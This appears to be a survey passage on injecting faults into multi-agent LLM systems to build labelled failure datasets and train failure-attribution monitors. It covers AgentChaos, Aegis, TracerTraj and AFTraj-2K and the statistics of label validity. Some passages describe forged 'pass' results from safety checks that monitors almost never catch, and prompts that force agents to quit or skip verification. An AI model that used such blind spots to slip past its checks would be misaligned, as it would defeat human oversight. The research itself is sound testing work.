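Every agent depends on calls to a language model, usually over the internet, and these calls can fail too. AgentChaos, a tool released in 2026, changes the model's responses before they reach the agent. It does this by modifying the code that sends web requests, so developers don't have to change the agent.

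AgentChaos has six basic faults: server errors, timeouts, empty responses, truncated responses, garbled characters and responses in the wrong format. Each can affect the text or the tool call in a response. Each can occur once, on every call, on a random 30% of calls, or on the first three calls only. That makes 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations. Another eight configurations are compound scenarios, such as a delay followed by an error, and nine vary the position of the fault, for a total of 65.

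The tool's log stores both the model's original response and the altered one that the agent received. Experimenters therefore know exactly which call was corrupted, but they must delete the original response before they ask a judge to diagnose the run. In the sales example, the analyst's model might list the totals for all the regions, with the South last, and AgentChaos might cut off the end of the list. The planner would then choose the largest remaining total. The label would identify the call and the fault, but would not attribute the failure to the analyst.

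The boundary between an infrastructure fault and an agent's mistake depends partly on naming. One of AgentChaos's compound scenarios puts outdated values into the arguments of a tool call. Jia and colleagues similarly alter arguments, but to simulate an agent's error. The two logs could be identical, yet the run would be labelled an API fault in one dataset and an agent's mistake in the other. Anyone combining such datasets needs to reconcile the labels first.

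AgentChaos tested five agent systems on four language models, mostly with programming, mathematics and knowledge questions. Its *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* gives the average loss across fault configurations. The figures below show the percentage-point drop in the share of tasks solved on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

| Language model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
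|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder, which passes work from planner to coder to debugger, lost nearly 50 points with every model. Some individual configurations caused larger losses, up to 84 points for a single early fault and 86 for a compound fault. MapCoder was the most vulnerable system with all four models, but the order of the other three changed. EvoMAC, for example, was the most robust with Claude and the second most vulnerable with the other models. These figures contradict the project's conclusion that the ranking of the systems is identical for all four models.

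Truncated responses did the most harm of the basic faults. Garbled characters did much less, causing a drop of under seven points. This is a little surprising, because AgentChaos's documentation describes garbled and misformatted responses as the most dangerous in practice. A likely explanation is that a language model can often understand text despite a few strange characters but can't recover text that is missing.

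### How agents recover

To measure how well agents recover from each type of fault, Jia and colleagues calculated a robustness score,

$$RS_f = \frac{N_{f,\text{success}}}{T_{\text{base}}},$$

where $T_{\text{base}}$ is the number of tasks that the system completed without a fault and $N_{f,\text{success}}$ is the number that it still completed with fault $f$. They tested three systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows scores for two of them: MetaGPT, in which agents write software in a fixed sequence, and Table-Critic, in which a judge agent checks answers and returns bad ones for correction.

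| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Blind trust | 0% | 6% with GPT-5; 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Ambiguous role | 24–32% | 79% with GPT-5; 91% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Contradictory or vague task | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| Unworkable plan | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Misdirected or duplicated messages | Over 93% | Not tested |

Corrupted prompts and requests did the most harm, while misdirected and duplicated messages did almost none because MetaGPT filters them out automatically. This is consistent with the high failure rates that Zhou and colleagues measured, because they also removed messages and altered their contents, whereas Jia and colleagues changed only how often a message arrived and who received it.

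Jia and colleagues attribute Table-Critic's better scores to its checking loop. That is plausible, but MetaGPT wrote code while Table-Critic answered questions about tables, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

DeepSeek-V3 did far better than GPT-5 under the blind trust fault, although it is the weaker model. In Table-Critic, the experimenters created this fault by telling the judge agent to trust the generator's answers without checking them and by inserting errors into the generator's reasoning. GPT-5 usually followed the instruction and let the errors through, whereas DeepSeek-V3 often disobeyed it and checked anyway. The fault is hard to attribute because correcting either the reasoning or the judge's prompt might have saved the run, but only one of the two agents can be labelled as responsible.

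In at least 85% of runs with a faulty tool call (a wrong tool, wrong arguments or malformed arguments), the system's retries and checks responded to the fault, and they fixed every fault they responded to. In some settings, more than a third of these repaired runs still failed. Jia and colleagues suggest that a repaired error can leave damage behind, such as lost context. But each task ran only once per condition, so some of these runs might have failed without any fault. Labelling these failures with the injected error would be risky, since the system had already corrected it.

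Recovery also depends on how an agent learns about the error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave open models a temporary error that a simple retry would have solved. When the error appeared in the usual place, inside the tool's result, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Woo and colleagues then restated the error in a new user message, added a sentence of advice, and kept the failed call in the history. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The advice may account for some of the gain. On another benchmark, which mixes visible errors with silent ones, success did not measurably improve.

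Two experimenters who inject the same server error could collect quite different numbers of failures because their frameworks present the error to the agent differently. A dataset's documentation should include the error exactly as the agent received it.

### Which faults are hardest to diagnose

Truncation, the most harmful basic fault in AgentChaos, was also the hardest to diagnose. Existing methods identified the right type of fault in less than 53% of all cases and the right step in less than 56%. For truncated responses, they identified the type only 4.3% of the time, though the project's documentation doesn't give the number of cases behind this figure, so its precision is unclear. A truncated response contains no error message, and the poor result that follows looks like the output of a weak model.

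For AgentChaosBench, Zhang, Li and colleagues injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications, with 25 runs per type, and removed all traces of the injection from the logs. They then asked language models to list the most likely faults. The table shows how often DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model tested, included the correct fault in its top three.

| Fault | Correct in top three, out of 25 |
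|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | 23 |
| Slow tool | 11 |
| Request goes to the wrong agent | 10 |
| Slow response from another agent | 7 |
| Altered tool result | 4 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | 3 |
| Same call repeated in a loop | 2 |
| Bypassed safety check | 1 |
| Oversized response fills the context | 0 |

Only the two faults with an explicit error message were easy to diagnose. DeepSeek-v4-pro's first choice was correct in 24.8% of cases overall. It missed most of the loops even though the log included a count of the repeated calls, so visible evidence doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

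A log of the same task without the fault raised the success of another model, Qwen3-14B, by 55 percentage points on oversized responses and by 35 on slow tools, but it didn't help with altered tool results or bypassed safety checks. A forged "pass" from a safety check looks like a real one, so a reader can spot it only by knowing that the check should have rejected the request.

AgentChaosBench verified that each fault left the intended signal in the log, but it didn't require the task to fail. A diagnosis can therefore be correct even if the fault didn't affect the outcome, so the benchmark measures something slightly different from failure attribution.

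### Loud and silent faults

Given these results, the experimenter can choose between loud faults, such as crashes and timeouts, and silent ones, such as a plausible but wrong value. Loud faults are easy to produce with a few lines of code and easy to confirm. They also make up most of the tool failures that people report. They are the obvious choice for testing whether a system survives ordinary breakdowns.

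Loud faults are less useful for training a model to attribute failures, partly because agents usually recover from them. In *AgentCheck* (2026), a testing tool for agents, five agent configurations passed about nine out of ten tests when the fault was in a tool's execution, but only about five out of ten when it was in the quality of the tool's data. When a loud fault causes a failure, an error message often shows where the fault occurred. A model trained mainly on such runs might learn to stop at the first error message, as Qwen3-8B did with the crash in the sales example.

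Silent failures are harder to attribute because a method has to compare what different agents said and received, often many steps apart. Zhou and colleagues classed a failure as silent if the run continued without an immediate sign of trouble. They found that 76.2% of failures were silent when part of a message was missing, but none were when the final handover of evidence never arrived.

Silent faults need more careful design. An altered value may have no effect because no agent uses it, or it may be impossible to find. The wrong file in the sales example is detectable because the 2023 dates appear at step 11. If the table had no dates and nothing else in the log contradicted it, even an expert would have to open the original file to discover the mistake, so training a model on such a case would reward guessing.

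For failure attribution, the most useful fault to inject is usually a silent error in an agent's own output, with enough evidence elsewhere in the log to expose it. Faults that produce visible error messages can still serve as distractions. If the experimenter changes a file at step 2 and leaves a harmless crash at step 6 in place, a model that only looks for error messages will attribute the failure to the wrong agent.

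## Turning a successful run into a labelled failure

To inject a silent error, such as using the wrong sales file, an experimenter needs a run that succeeded without the error. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Run the agents on many tasks with known answers and keep the runs that succeed.
2. Choose a step in one of these runs and a kind of error.
3. Write a corrupted version of the action at that step. A language model usually does this, because the error has to fit the task.
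4. Continue the run. The steps before the error stay as they were, and the agents respond to the corrupted action as they would to any other.
5. Check the outcome. If the agents still succeed, discard the run and try another error.
6. Store the failed run with a label for the agent, the step and, in some datasets, the kind of error.

Suppose the three agents answered the sales question correctly. The searcher opened the 2024 file at step 2, the analyst fixed a crash at step 7 and added up the sales by region at step 8, and the planner answered "South" at step 12.

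The experimenter first tries a calculation error at step 8. A language model rewrites the analyst's code so that the code leaves out the South, and the agents continue. At step 12, the planner notices that the totals cover three regions instead of four and asks for the missing one. The analyst supplies it, and the planner answers "South". The run contains an error but doesn't fail, so the experimenter discards it.

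In the next attempt, the searcher opens the 2023 file at step 2, no agent objects, and the planner answers "North". The experimenter keeps this run and labels it (searcher, 2), with "wrong file" as the kind of error.

The notation for corrections also describes injections. If $\Pi$ is the operation that corrupts an action, the new run is

$$\tilde{\tau} = \mathcal{R}(\tau, t, \Pi(a_t)),$$

and the experimenter keeps it if $\Omega(\tau) = 1$ and $\Omega(\tilde{\tau}) = 0$. The label is $(\mu(t), t)$. Someone diagnosing a natural failure has to search for a correction that would have rescued the run. Here the experimenter already has the successful version, although it takes a separate check to confirm that the injected error made the difference.

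Who&When Pro was also built by injecting errors into successful runs, but three other datasets show how the details can vary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built TracerTraj to train the attribution model in *AgenTracer*. In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a larger dataset of the same name. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built AFTraj-2K for a monitor that reads a run in progress and raises an alarm at the first decisive error.

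| | TracerTraj | Aegis | AFTraj-2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled failures | 2,476 | 9,533 | 1,114 |
| Origin of the failures | Injected and natural | All injected | 728 injected, 386 natural |
| Faulty agents per injected failure | One | Often several | One |
| Contents of the label | Agent and step | Agents and kinds of error | Agent and step |

### Which successful runs to start from

A run can contain mistakes and still end in a correct answer. The searcher might open the 2023 file by mistake, notice the dates and go back for the right one. If the experimenter then injects a calculation error into that run, the log contains two mistakes but only the injected one is labelled.

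Zhang, Zhu and colleagues have another reason to want clean runs. Their monitor also trains on successful runs, in which every step counts as safe, and a hidden mistake would teach it to ignore a warning sign. They therefore apply three filters:

- The answer must match the reference strictly. For maths, a program checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.
- The run must contain no tool errors, empty answers or similar faults.
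- GPT-5.4 must judge that each turn serves the agent's stated sub-goal.

A final round of checks reduced the successful coding runs from 411 to 361, because in some runs the testing agent had never run the tests itself. It removed only one of 396 successful maths runs. Both sets of runs had already passed earlier checks, so the figures don't show what share of all successes the checks removed in total.

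The filter for tool errors would probably reject the sales run, since the analyst's code crashed at step 6 before the analyst repaired it. Failures made from runs that pass the filter are likely to contain fewer harmless error messages than natural failures. An attribution model trained on them therefore gets fewer examples in which code crashes but something else causes the failure.

The other two teams accept any run with the right answer. Kong and colleagues also try to make their runs repeatable, so that any later failure comes from the injection. They use GPT-4o-mini for every agent, fix the random seed and set the temperature to zero, which minimises randomness in the model's choice of words.

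### Choosing the step and writing the error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that picks $K$ random steps from each successful run. DeepSeek-R1 corrupts the action at one of these steps, and the agents continue from there. If the corrupted run fails, it enters the dataset and the algorithm moves on to the next successful run, so each successful run yields at most one failure. If the agents recover, DeepSeek-R1 corrupts another of the $K$ steps in the original run. The paper doesn't give the value of $K$.

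The paper's appendix describes the choice of step differently. Its prompt for programming tasks gives DeepSeek-R1 the whole run and the correct answer, with instructions to find the "most critical step" to change and to focus on steps where agents write code or make key decisions about the algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 may have chosen only among the randomly sampled steps, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two descriptions.

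Random sampling spreads the attempts evenly over the log, while the prompt concentrates them on a few central steps. An attribution model could therefore score well on the prompted data by learning which steps look central, without finding the error.

The prompt also includes information about previous attempts, which may help DeepSeek-R1 find a more damaging error after the agents recover. The prompt's examples of suitable errors are crude; one makes a function return nothing instead of its result.

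Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also choose the step at random, excluding the first and last, and draw the kind of error from a short list. The maths list contains calculation slips, finishing too early, shortcuts in verification and misread verdicts. The coding list contains bugs, skipped verification and misread verdicts.

Kong and colleagues use the 14 failure modes in MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues. They give a language model, which they call the manipulator, an instruction for one of these modes. The manipulator then either alters the agent's input or replaces the agent's response, and the choice between the two is random.

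An injected error can be unrealistic even if its category comes from natural failures. Kong and colleagues argue that their errors are realistic because MAST comes from such failures. But to imitate an agent that stops too early, they instruct the manipulator to "FORCE the agent to QUIT prematurely" and to stop just before success. An agent that stops early on its own probably does so because it wrongly believes it has finished, and its log may read quite differently.

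Some of the error-type labels are also doubtful. When the manipulator replaces a response, its instructions require the new response to be factually wrong, whichever type of error it is imitating. A run labelled "withholding information" may therefore also contain a false statement that the label doesn't cover.

Another problem is that the mode MAST calls failing to ask for clarification has two conflicting definitions. The manipulator follows MAST and makes an agent act on assumptions instead of asking, but the prompt for the attribution models defines the same code as giving unclear instructions to other agents. Aegis contains 1,758 of these errors, and a model that applied the prompt's definition correctly could easily mislabel them.

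The mix of errors also reflects the experiment's design. Each of the 14 modes occurs between 1,513 and 2,310 times. Inter-agent misalignment accounts for about 42% of the errors, largely because six of the 14 modes belong to that category. Its share was 32% in the runs that Cemri and colleagues studied.

### Several faulty agents in one run

Before each run, Kong and colleagues write an injection plan that lists the agents to corrupt and the errors each should make. They use several plans for the same successful run. Code wrapped around each agent intercepts its turns if the agent is in the plan and passes them to the manipulator. A failed run contains 2.6 injected errors on average.

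A run with two independent errors may have no decisive error. If a plan makes the searcher open the 2023 file and the analyst leave out the South, correcting either error alone doesn't produce the answer "South".

Aegis avoids this difficulty by labelling each run with every agent and error in the plan. The label doesn't include steps, so the dataset can't directly train a model to find the step where a run went wrong. In some cases, the label also does little to narrow down which agents were at fault. In MacNet, a framework that connects agents in configurable networks, the plans corrupt an average of 3.6 agents out of four, so a method that blamed every agent would be right about most of them.

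DyLAN is a framework that changes which agents interact during a run, so an agent in the plan might have little or no part in the run that follows. This is probably why Kong and colleagues revise the labels for such systems afterwards, though they don't describe the revision in detail.

### Re-running the agents or rewriting the log

After injecting an error, an experimenter can let the real agents continue or have a language model write what happens next. The two logs may look alike, but only the first shows how the agents respond to the error. If the real analyst receives the 2023 file and misses the dates, the experimenter learns that this analyst can make that mistake. The same mistake in a continuation written by a language model shows only that the model generated it as a plausible next step.

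The main text of *AgentForesight* describes re-running the system after every injection. But according to its appendix, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues re-run the agents from the corrupted step only for general tasks such as web research. For the shorter maths and coding tasks, they instead rewrite the targeted turn in the existing log. These shorter tasks supply 580 of the 728 injected failures, so by that account about 80% came from rewritten turns.

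In one example, an agent writes a program that checks whether a word is a palindrome, then runs the tests, and all of them pass. A second agent, CodeTester, runs them again at step 7 with the same result. In the rewritten step 9, CodeTester claims to see signs of an error in the program, and at step 10 it announces that the tests have failed. The label is (CodeTester, 9), and the kind of error is a misread verdict.

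The program in this example still works, but the run counts as a failure because the agents rejected a correct solution. Anyone using the dataset needs to know that a run can be labelled a failure even when its code has no bug.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues discard an injection if the run still succeeds or if the rewriting didn't change the turn. But checking whether the run succeeds tests recovery only if the agents can respond to the error. If the later turns stay fixed or come from the model that wrote the fault, the real agents can't repair it.

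*StepFinder* uses a language model to write whole failed runs. It first runs agents on training tasks to obtain some natural failures. For each failure, it gives the model the question, the correct answer and the list of agents, and asks for a different line of reasoning with a different root cause. The model writes the log and names the responsible agent and step at the same time.

This produced 17 runs for each of 92 tasks (1,564 training examples) and 14 runs for each of another 186 (2,604 examples). The totals are exact multiples of the task counts, which suggests that no outcome check removed any runs. The paper also doesn't describe rerunning the agents to see whether they would fail.

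These examples are synthetic failures, but they aren't injected failures in the usual sense, since they don't start from a successful run and no actual system failed. Their labels are correct only if the log the model wrote matches the intended failure. If the intended root cause was at step 5 but the model made an earlier mistake at step 3, the label would be wrong, and the procedure would not detect it.

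Rewriting, though, doesn't require access to the original tools or websites, and an experimenter can generate as many examples as the budget allows. Those examples may be good enough for teaching a model what logs look like, but the experimenter has to run the team to find out which errors make it fail.

### How many attempts end in failure

Of the four papers, only *Aegis* reports how often injections make a run fail. The table shows the rates for five of its six frameworks.

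| Framework | Attempts that ended in failure | Corrupted agents, on average | Failures in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Debate | 76.5% | 1.9 out of 3 | 2,404 |
| Magentic-One | 54.5% | 1.0 out of 5 | 449 |
| MacNet | 51.4% | 3.6 out of 4 | 2,359 |
| AgentVerse | 43.8% | 3.0 out of 4 | 1,995 |
| DyLAN | 34.1% | 2.9 out of 4 | 1,845 |

The dataset contains 9,052 failures from these five frameworks. If Kong and colleagues kept every failure they produced, the rates imply about 18,500 attempts, of which roughly half still succeeded and so were useless for the dataset. Half is a high proportion, given that the manipulator is instructed to cause failure and most plans corrupt several agents.

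Kong and colleagues suggest that LLM-Debate's rigid structure makes it vulnerable and that DyLAN may be better at correcting itself. The numbers fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the frameworks also differ in their tasks and in how many agents the plans corrupt. In LLM-Debate, for example, three agents argue and settle on a consensus. Corrupting two of them gives the wrong answer a majority, which could explain the high failure rate even if rigidity plays no part.

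None of the four papers reports how much money or computing time its dataset took to build. The success rates give a rough idea of the relative effort. If each attempt produces a failure with probability $p$, an experimenter needs $1/p$ attempts per failure on average, which is 1.3 for LLM-Debate and 2.9 for DyLAN. Every attempt requires the agents to redo most of a task, plus the calls that write the error.

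### Adding natural failures

Some runs fail without any injection. Two of the teams label these natural failures and add them to their datasets.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues label failed runs by trying corrections. DeepSeek-R1 reads the log, any error messages and the correct answer, and proposes a small fix for the first step. The agents then continue from the corrected step. If they still fail, DeepSeek-R1 moves to the next step of the original log, and repeats this until a correction makes the run succeed. In the sales example, it would correct steps 0, 1 and 2 in turn, and the third re-run would produce "South".

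This follows the definition of a decisive error closely, but it can take many re-runs when the log is long and the error comes late. A run of 100 steps could need 100 re-runs, whereas an injection needs at most $K$. The appendix again differs from the algorithm, because its prompt has the model name the critical step directly. A re-run that confirms such a guess wouldn't rule out that an earlier correction would also have worked.

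TracerTraj's labelled failures came from a pool of 4,655 runs.

| Domain | Runs collected | Failures with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2,170 | 1,288 |
| Maths | 1,185 | 630 |
| General tasks | 1,300 | 558 |

The pool includes both successful and failed runs, so the difference between the two columns isn't a rejection rate for injections. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 2,476 labelled failures are injected, so when a model trained on TracerTraj does well, we can't tell how much fault injection contributed.

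Zhang, Zhu and colleagues label their natural failures with a panel of language-model judges, without re-running them with corrections. Five calls to GPT-5.4 each propose up to three candidate steps. Three more calls check every candidate against four questions: whether the step exists, whether it contains a substantive error, whether that error caused the failure, and whether it is the earliest such error. A candidate passes only if at least two of the three checks return "yes" to all four questions.

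The requirement is strict, but all eight calls go to the same model. If GPT-5.4 tends to misread a certain kind of log, it may well do so in several calls, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

A case from the paper shows how a label can go wrong. The question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera, and the reference answer was "no". The manager agent answered "yes" at step 1 without looking anything up, repeated the answer at step 2 and then submitted it. The dataset labels step 2 as the decisive error, while the trained monitor flagged step 1. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues count this as a mistake by the monitor, but step 1 seems to fit their own definition better, since a correct answer there would probably have made the run succeed.

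The counts in the paper's appendix show how unevenly injected and natural failures are spread over the tasks.

| AFTraj-2K | Coding | Maths | General tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 361 | 395 | 402 | 1,158 |
| Injected failures | 247 | 333 | 148 | 728 |
| Natural failures | 0 | 64 | 322 | 386 |

All the coding failures are injected, while most of the failures on general tasks are natural, which complicates any comparison between injected and natural failures. The simple classifier beat GPT-4.1 on AFTraj's injected errors and lost to it on the natural ones, but this may be partly due to the difference between maths or coding logs and research logs.

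### What discarding recovered runs does to the data

By keeping only failures, the experimenter favours errors that the agents can't repair. Let $q_e$ be the probability of choosing error $e$ for an attempt, and $p_e$ the probability that the run then fails. With one attempt per run, the share of error $e$ among the failures in the dataset is

$$P(e \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{q_e\, p_e}{\sum_{e'} q_{e'}\, p_{e'}}.$$

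Suppose the experimenter injects the searcher's wrong file and the analyst's missing region equally often. If the wrong file makes the run fail 60% of the time and the missing region only 20%, the wrong file will account for 75% of the failures. Searchers would then appear to make most of the mistakes in the dataset, although only half of the injected errors were theirs.

The rates in *Aegis* imply a similar shift between frameworks. If Kong and colleagues kept every failure, DyLAN accounted for about 29% of the attempts across the five frameworks but 20% of the failures, while LLM-Debate accounted for 17% of the attempts and 27% of the failures. The training data for an attribution model would therefore contain relatively few examples from DyLAN, the framework that most often succeeded despite an injected fault.

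Trying several errors on each run, as the *AgenTracer* algorithm does, reduces this imbalance between fragile and robust runs because robust runs get more chances to fail. But within each run, the algorithm still favours the steps where an error does the most damage.

Natural failures go through the same selection, since they also consist of errors that no agent repaired, and the same formula applies to them. But their $q_e$ depends on which mistakes the agents tend to make, whereas the experimenter or a language model sets it for injected failures. Discarding the successful runs would leave a realistic mix of errors only if the injected errors were realistic before the filter.

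Starting from a success also limits injected failures to tasks that the agents can solve at least sometimes, whereas many natural failures come from tasks that are too hard for them. AFTraj-2K's composition reflects this. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain that successful maths and coding runs were plentiful and easy to corrupt in a controlled way, while the research tasks produced many failures without injection.

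The procedure also removes most examples of recovery. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues discard an injected run if the agents repair the error, and they try to exclude successful runs with repaired mistakes from their safe examples. A monitor trained on the remaining data has few chances to learn that an error can be harmless if another agent repairs it.

The trained monitor raised a false alarm on only four of 169 successful runs. Three of those four were maths runs in which a verifier first reported a wrong answer and then corrected itself. Three cases are too few to establish the cause, but a model trained on few examples of recovery could be expected to make this kind of mistake.

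Experimenters could keep the recovered runs with little extra work, since the runs already exist. The discarded attempt on the sales question would need a separate label recording that the analyst made an error at step 8, the planner discovered it at step 12 and the run succeeded. The run shouldn't count as a failure, but it would give a model an example of an error to detect without identifying it as the cause of a failure.

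## Checking that the injected error caused the failure

Zhang, Wang and colleagues regard the label of an injected failure as correct "by definition". This is true under two conditions.

First, the system must be deterministic, meaning that the agents always continue in the same way from the same log. Undoing the injection then gives back the original run. In the notation for corrections,

$$\mathcal{R}(\tilde{\tau}, t, a_t) = \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \Omega(\tau) = 1,$$

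so the pair $(\mu(t), t)$ belongs to the set of candidates for blame. Second, no agent may have made an earlier mistake whose correction would also have saved the run, because the decisive error is the earliest candidate.

(The printed formula for these candidates in *AgenTracer*, Equation 4, is the one that swaps success and failure. The paper's algorithm has the values right.)

### How the label can be wrong

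The run might have failed anyway. If the analyst leaves out a region in one run out of five even with the right file, you can't tell from the log of a failed run whether the run would have succeeded without the injection.

A second error may also have caused the failure. For example, the analyst might notice the 2023 dates, get the 2024 file from the searcher, and then leave out the South. The agents have repaired the injected error, but the run fails and the label is still (searcher, 2). The label could still be right, because repairing the error may have made the log longer and the analyst more likely to make a mistake. In that case, undoing the injection would usually save the run. But if the analyst leaves out the South just as often without the injection, the injection is irrelevant to the failure.

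Finally, the run may contain a correctable mistake from before the injection. Suppose the planner forgot to mention the year at step 0. This did no harm in the original run because the searcher chose the 2024 file anyway. After the injection, the analyst sees dates from 2023 but has no reason to object. If the planner had named the year, the analyst would have caught the wrong file. The planner's omission is then the earliest correctable mistake, even though undoing the injection would also have saved the run.

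To test for this, the experimenter has to correct the planner's request, inject the wrong file again at step 2, and let the agents continue. Without the second injection, the searcher would choose its own file, probably the right one, and the run would succeed regardless of the planner's request. Correcting any step before the injection would then appear to prevent the failure.

The formal definition that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues give for AFTraj-2K has this problem. It selects the earliest step at which some correct turn could lead to a successful continuation. For an injected failure, the original successful run provides such a continuation from the first step, so the definition would always select that step. In practice, they label the injected step. Their description in words, an error from which no later step can recover, also differs from the formal definition. It is safer to consider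 only actions that were mistakes, and to ask how much correcting each one raises the chance of success.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs repeatable

Kong and colleagues rely on a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed to ensure that any failure in Aegis is "a direct result of our intervention".

A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0 it always picks the token with the highest score, so there is no random draw for the seed to control. But the scores can vary slightly between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests the chip is processing. If two tokens have almost the same score, this variation can change which one is picked, and from then on the two runs contain different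 text. The company that serves the model may also update its software between runs.

These differences can change the outcome of a run. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini, the model Kong and colleagues used, disagreed at temperature 0 on about 15% of labels for whether a task was solved. If half of the disagreements are successes that turned into failures, and the model solves about a third of its tasks, as it did in Gurram's main comparison, more than a fifth of the solved tasks would fail on a repeat. Temperature 0 therefore doesn't guarantee stable outcomes, though the agents in Aegis may well be more stable, because Gurram's setup provoked many malformed tool calls.

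Tool outputs can also vary between runs. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran the recorded commands of 94 coding runs and could not reproduce 24 of the runs exactly. Some programs printed random identifiers, for example, or listed the same items in a different order. *AgentCheck* reduces this variation by storing each tool response and returning it when the agent makes a matching call, but the model's own output can still vary.

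Shen and colleagues also ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, at a temperature of 0.7. The agent solved 77 tasks every time, 28 never, and the other 45 only some of the time. If someone picks a successful run at random to inject an error into, we estimate from these counts that another attempt at the same task, without the error, would fail about 8% of the time. Three quarters of the successful runs came from the 77 tasks the agent always solved. For the remaining quarter, which came from the 45 tasks with mixed results, another attempt would fail about 32% of the time.

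A simple precaution is therefore to inject errors only into tasks that the agents solve repeatedly. But this shifts the dataset further towards easy tasks.

### Clean and corrupted continuations

For agents, a control like the one in Netflix's chaos experiments takes four steps.

1. Rebuild the state of the system as it was just before step $t$.
2. Run several clean continuations. The agent's original action at step $t$ stays in place, and the agents act freely afterwards.
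3. Run several corrupted continuations, which differ only in having the injected action at step $t$.
4. Apply the same step limit and outcome check to both groups, and compare how often they fail.

The clean continuations keep the searcher's original action because, if the searcher could choose again, it might open the 2023 file without any injection, and the control group would then contain the mistake being tested.

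Let $p_0$ be the failure rate of the clean continuations and $p_1$ that of the corrupted ones. Then the share of the kept failures that are due to the fault is at least

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

Suppose $p_0 = 0.2$ and $p_1 = 0.7$. Out of 100 corrupted continuations, 70 fail and enter the dataset. Without the fault, about 20 of the 100 would have failed. At worst, all 20 are among the 70, which leaves 50 failures caused by the fault, or 71% of the 70. The share is higher if the fault makes some runs succeed that would otherwise have failed, perhaps by prompting the agents to check their work, because then fewer than 20 of the 70 would have failed anyway. We can't tell from this calculation which of the 70 labels are wrong.

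For a given $p_0$, labels are less reliable when the injected faults cause fewer failures. If LLM-Debate and DyLAN both failed 10% of the time without a fault, their failure rates in Aegis (76.5% and 34.1%) would imply that the injections caused at least 87% of LLM-Debate's failures and at least 71% of DyLAN's. Clean continuations are therefore most useful for the systems that withstand faults best.

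Trying one error after another until a run fails also increases the risk of blaming an error that had no effect. Suppose a run fails 10% of the time by chance and the injected errors are all harmless. Five attempts then have a 41% chance of producing at least one failure, and the experimenter would blame the failure on the last error injected.

A few clean successes provide little information about $p_0$. A system that fails 31% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so eight clean successes can't rule out a $p_0$ of 0.31 at the 95% confidence level. The table shows how the upper bound on $p_0$ falls with more runs, and what it implies if $p_1$ is known to be 0.7.

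| Clean continuations, all successful | $p_0$ could still be as high as | Failures due to the fault, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | No guarantee |
| 3 | 0.63 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.31 | 55% |
| 14 | 0.19 | 72% |
| 29 | 0.10 | 86% |
| 59 | 0.05 | 93% |

Showing that the fault makes some difference takes fewer runs. With eight corrupted and eight clean continuations, the difference is significant on a one-sided Fisher's exact test if four corrupted continuations and no clean ones fail ($p = 0.04$), but not if only three corrupted ones fail.

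Running 59 clean continuations for each of several thousand failures would take a lot of compute, but a dataset's makers can estimate the overall share of wrong labels with far fewer runs. Running one clean continuation for each of 200 randomly chosen injection attempts would give the average $p_0$ to within about six percentage points. The sample would have to include attempts from which the system recovered, since $p_1$ is the failure rate over all attempts.

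### What the datasets check

The procedures described for the three datasets fall well short of this.

| | TracerTraj | Aegis | AFTraj-2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the run succeeds without the fault | The original run | The original run, at temperature 0 | The original run, filtered for hidden mistakes |
| Corrupted continuations per injected error | One | One | One, or a rewritten log |
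| Clean continuations | None | None | None |
| Check that the fault took effect | None described | Revised labels for some systems | The targeted turn must have changed |

The original run counts as at most one clean success, and even that overstates the evidence, because the experimenter chose the run after seeing it succeed. A task that the agents solve only once in 20 attempts can still enter the dataset through that one lucky run.

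Most of the labels may still be right. If we use the 8% failure rate from Shen and colleagues' coding tasks and assume that half of all injections cause a failure, at least 84% of the kept failures would be due to the fault. The three datasets use different agents and tasks, though, so this is only a rough estimate.

AFTraj-2K's filters help with the problem of earlier mistakes. But a rewritten log has no corrupted continuation to compare with a clean one.

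Aegis needs additional controls because it often corrupts several agents in the same run. Clean continuations could show that the whole injection plan caused the failure, but the label also names each corrupted agent, so an agent whose error had no effect gets the same label as the one that caused the failure. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to test the errors separately and in combination. A plan that corrupts three agents requires eight versions of the run, including the clean one.

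### Following the chance of success through a run

Shen and colleagues come closest to applying the full test, although they study natural failures. They define the prefix value $V(h_t)$ as the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues from the log $h_t$ with its remaining steps. For an injection, $p_0$ is one minus the prefix value after the original action, and $p_1$ is one minus the prefix value after the injected action, so $p_1 - p_0$ is the drop in value from the original action to the injected one.

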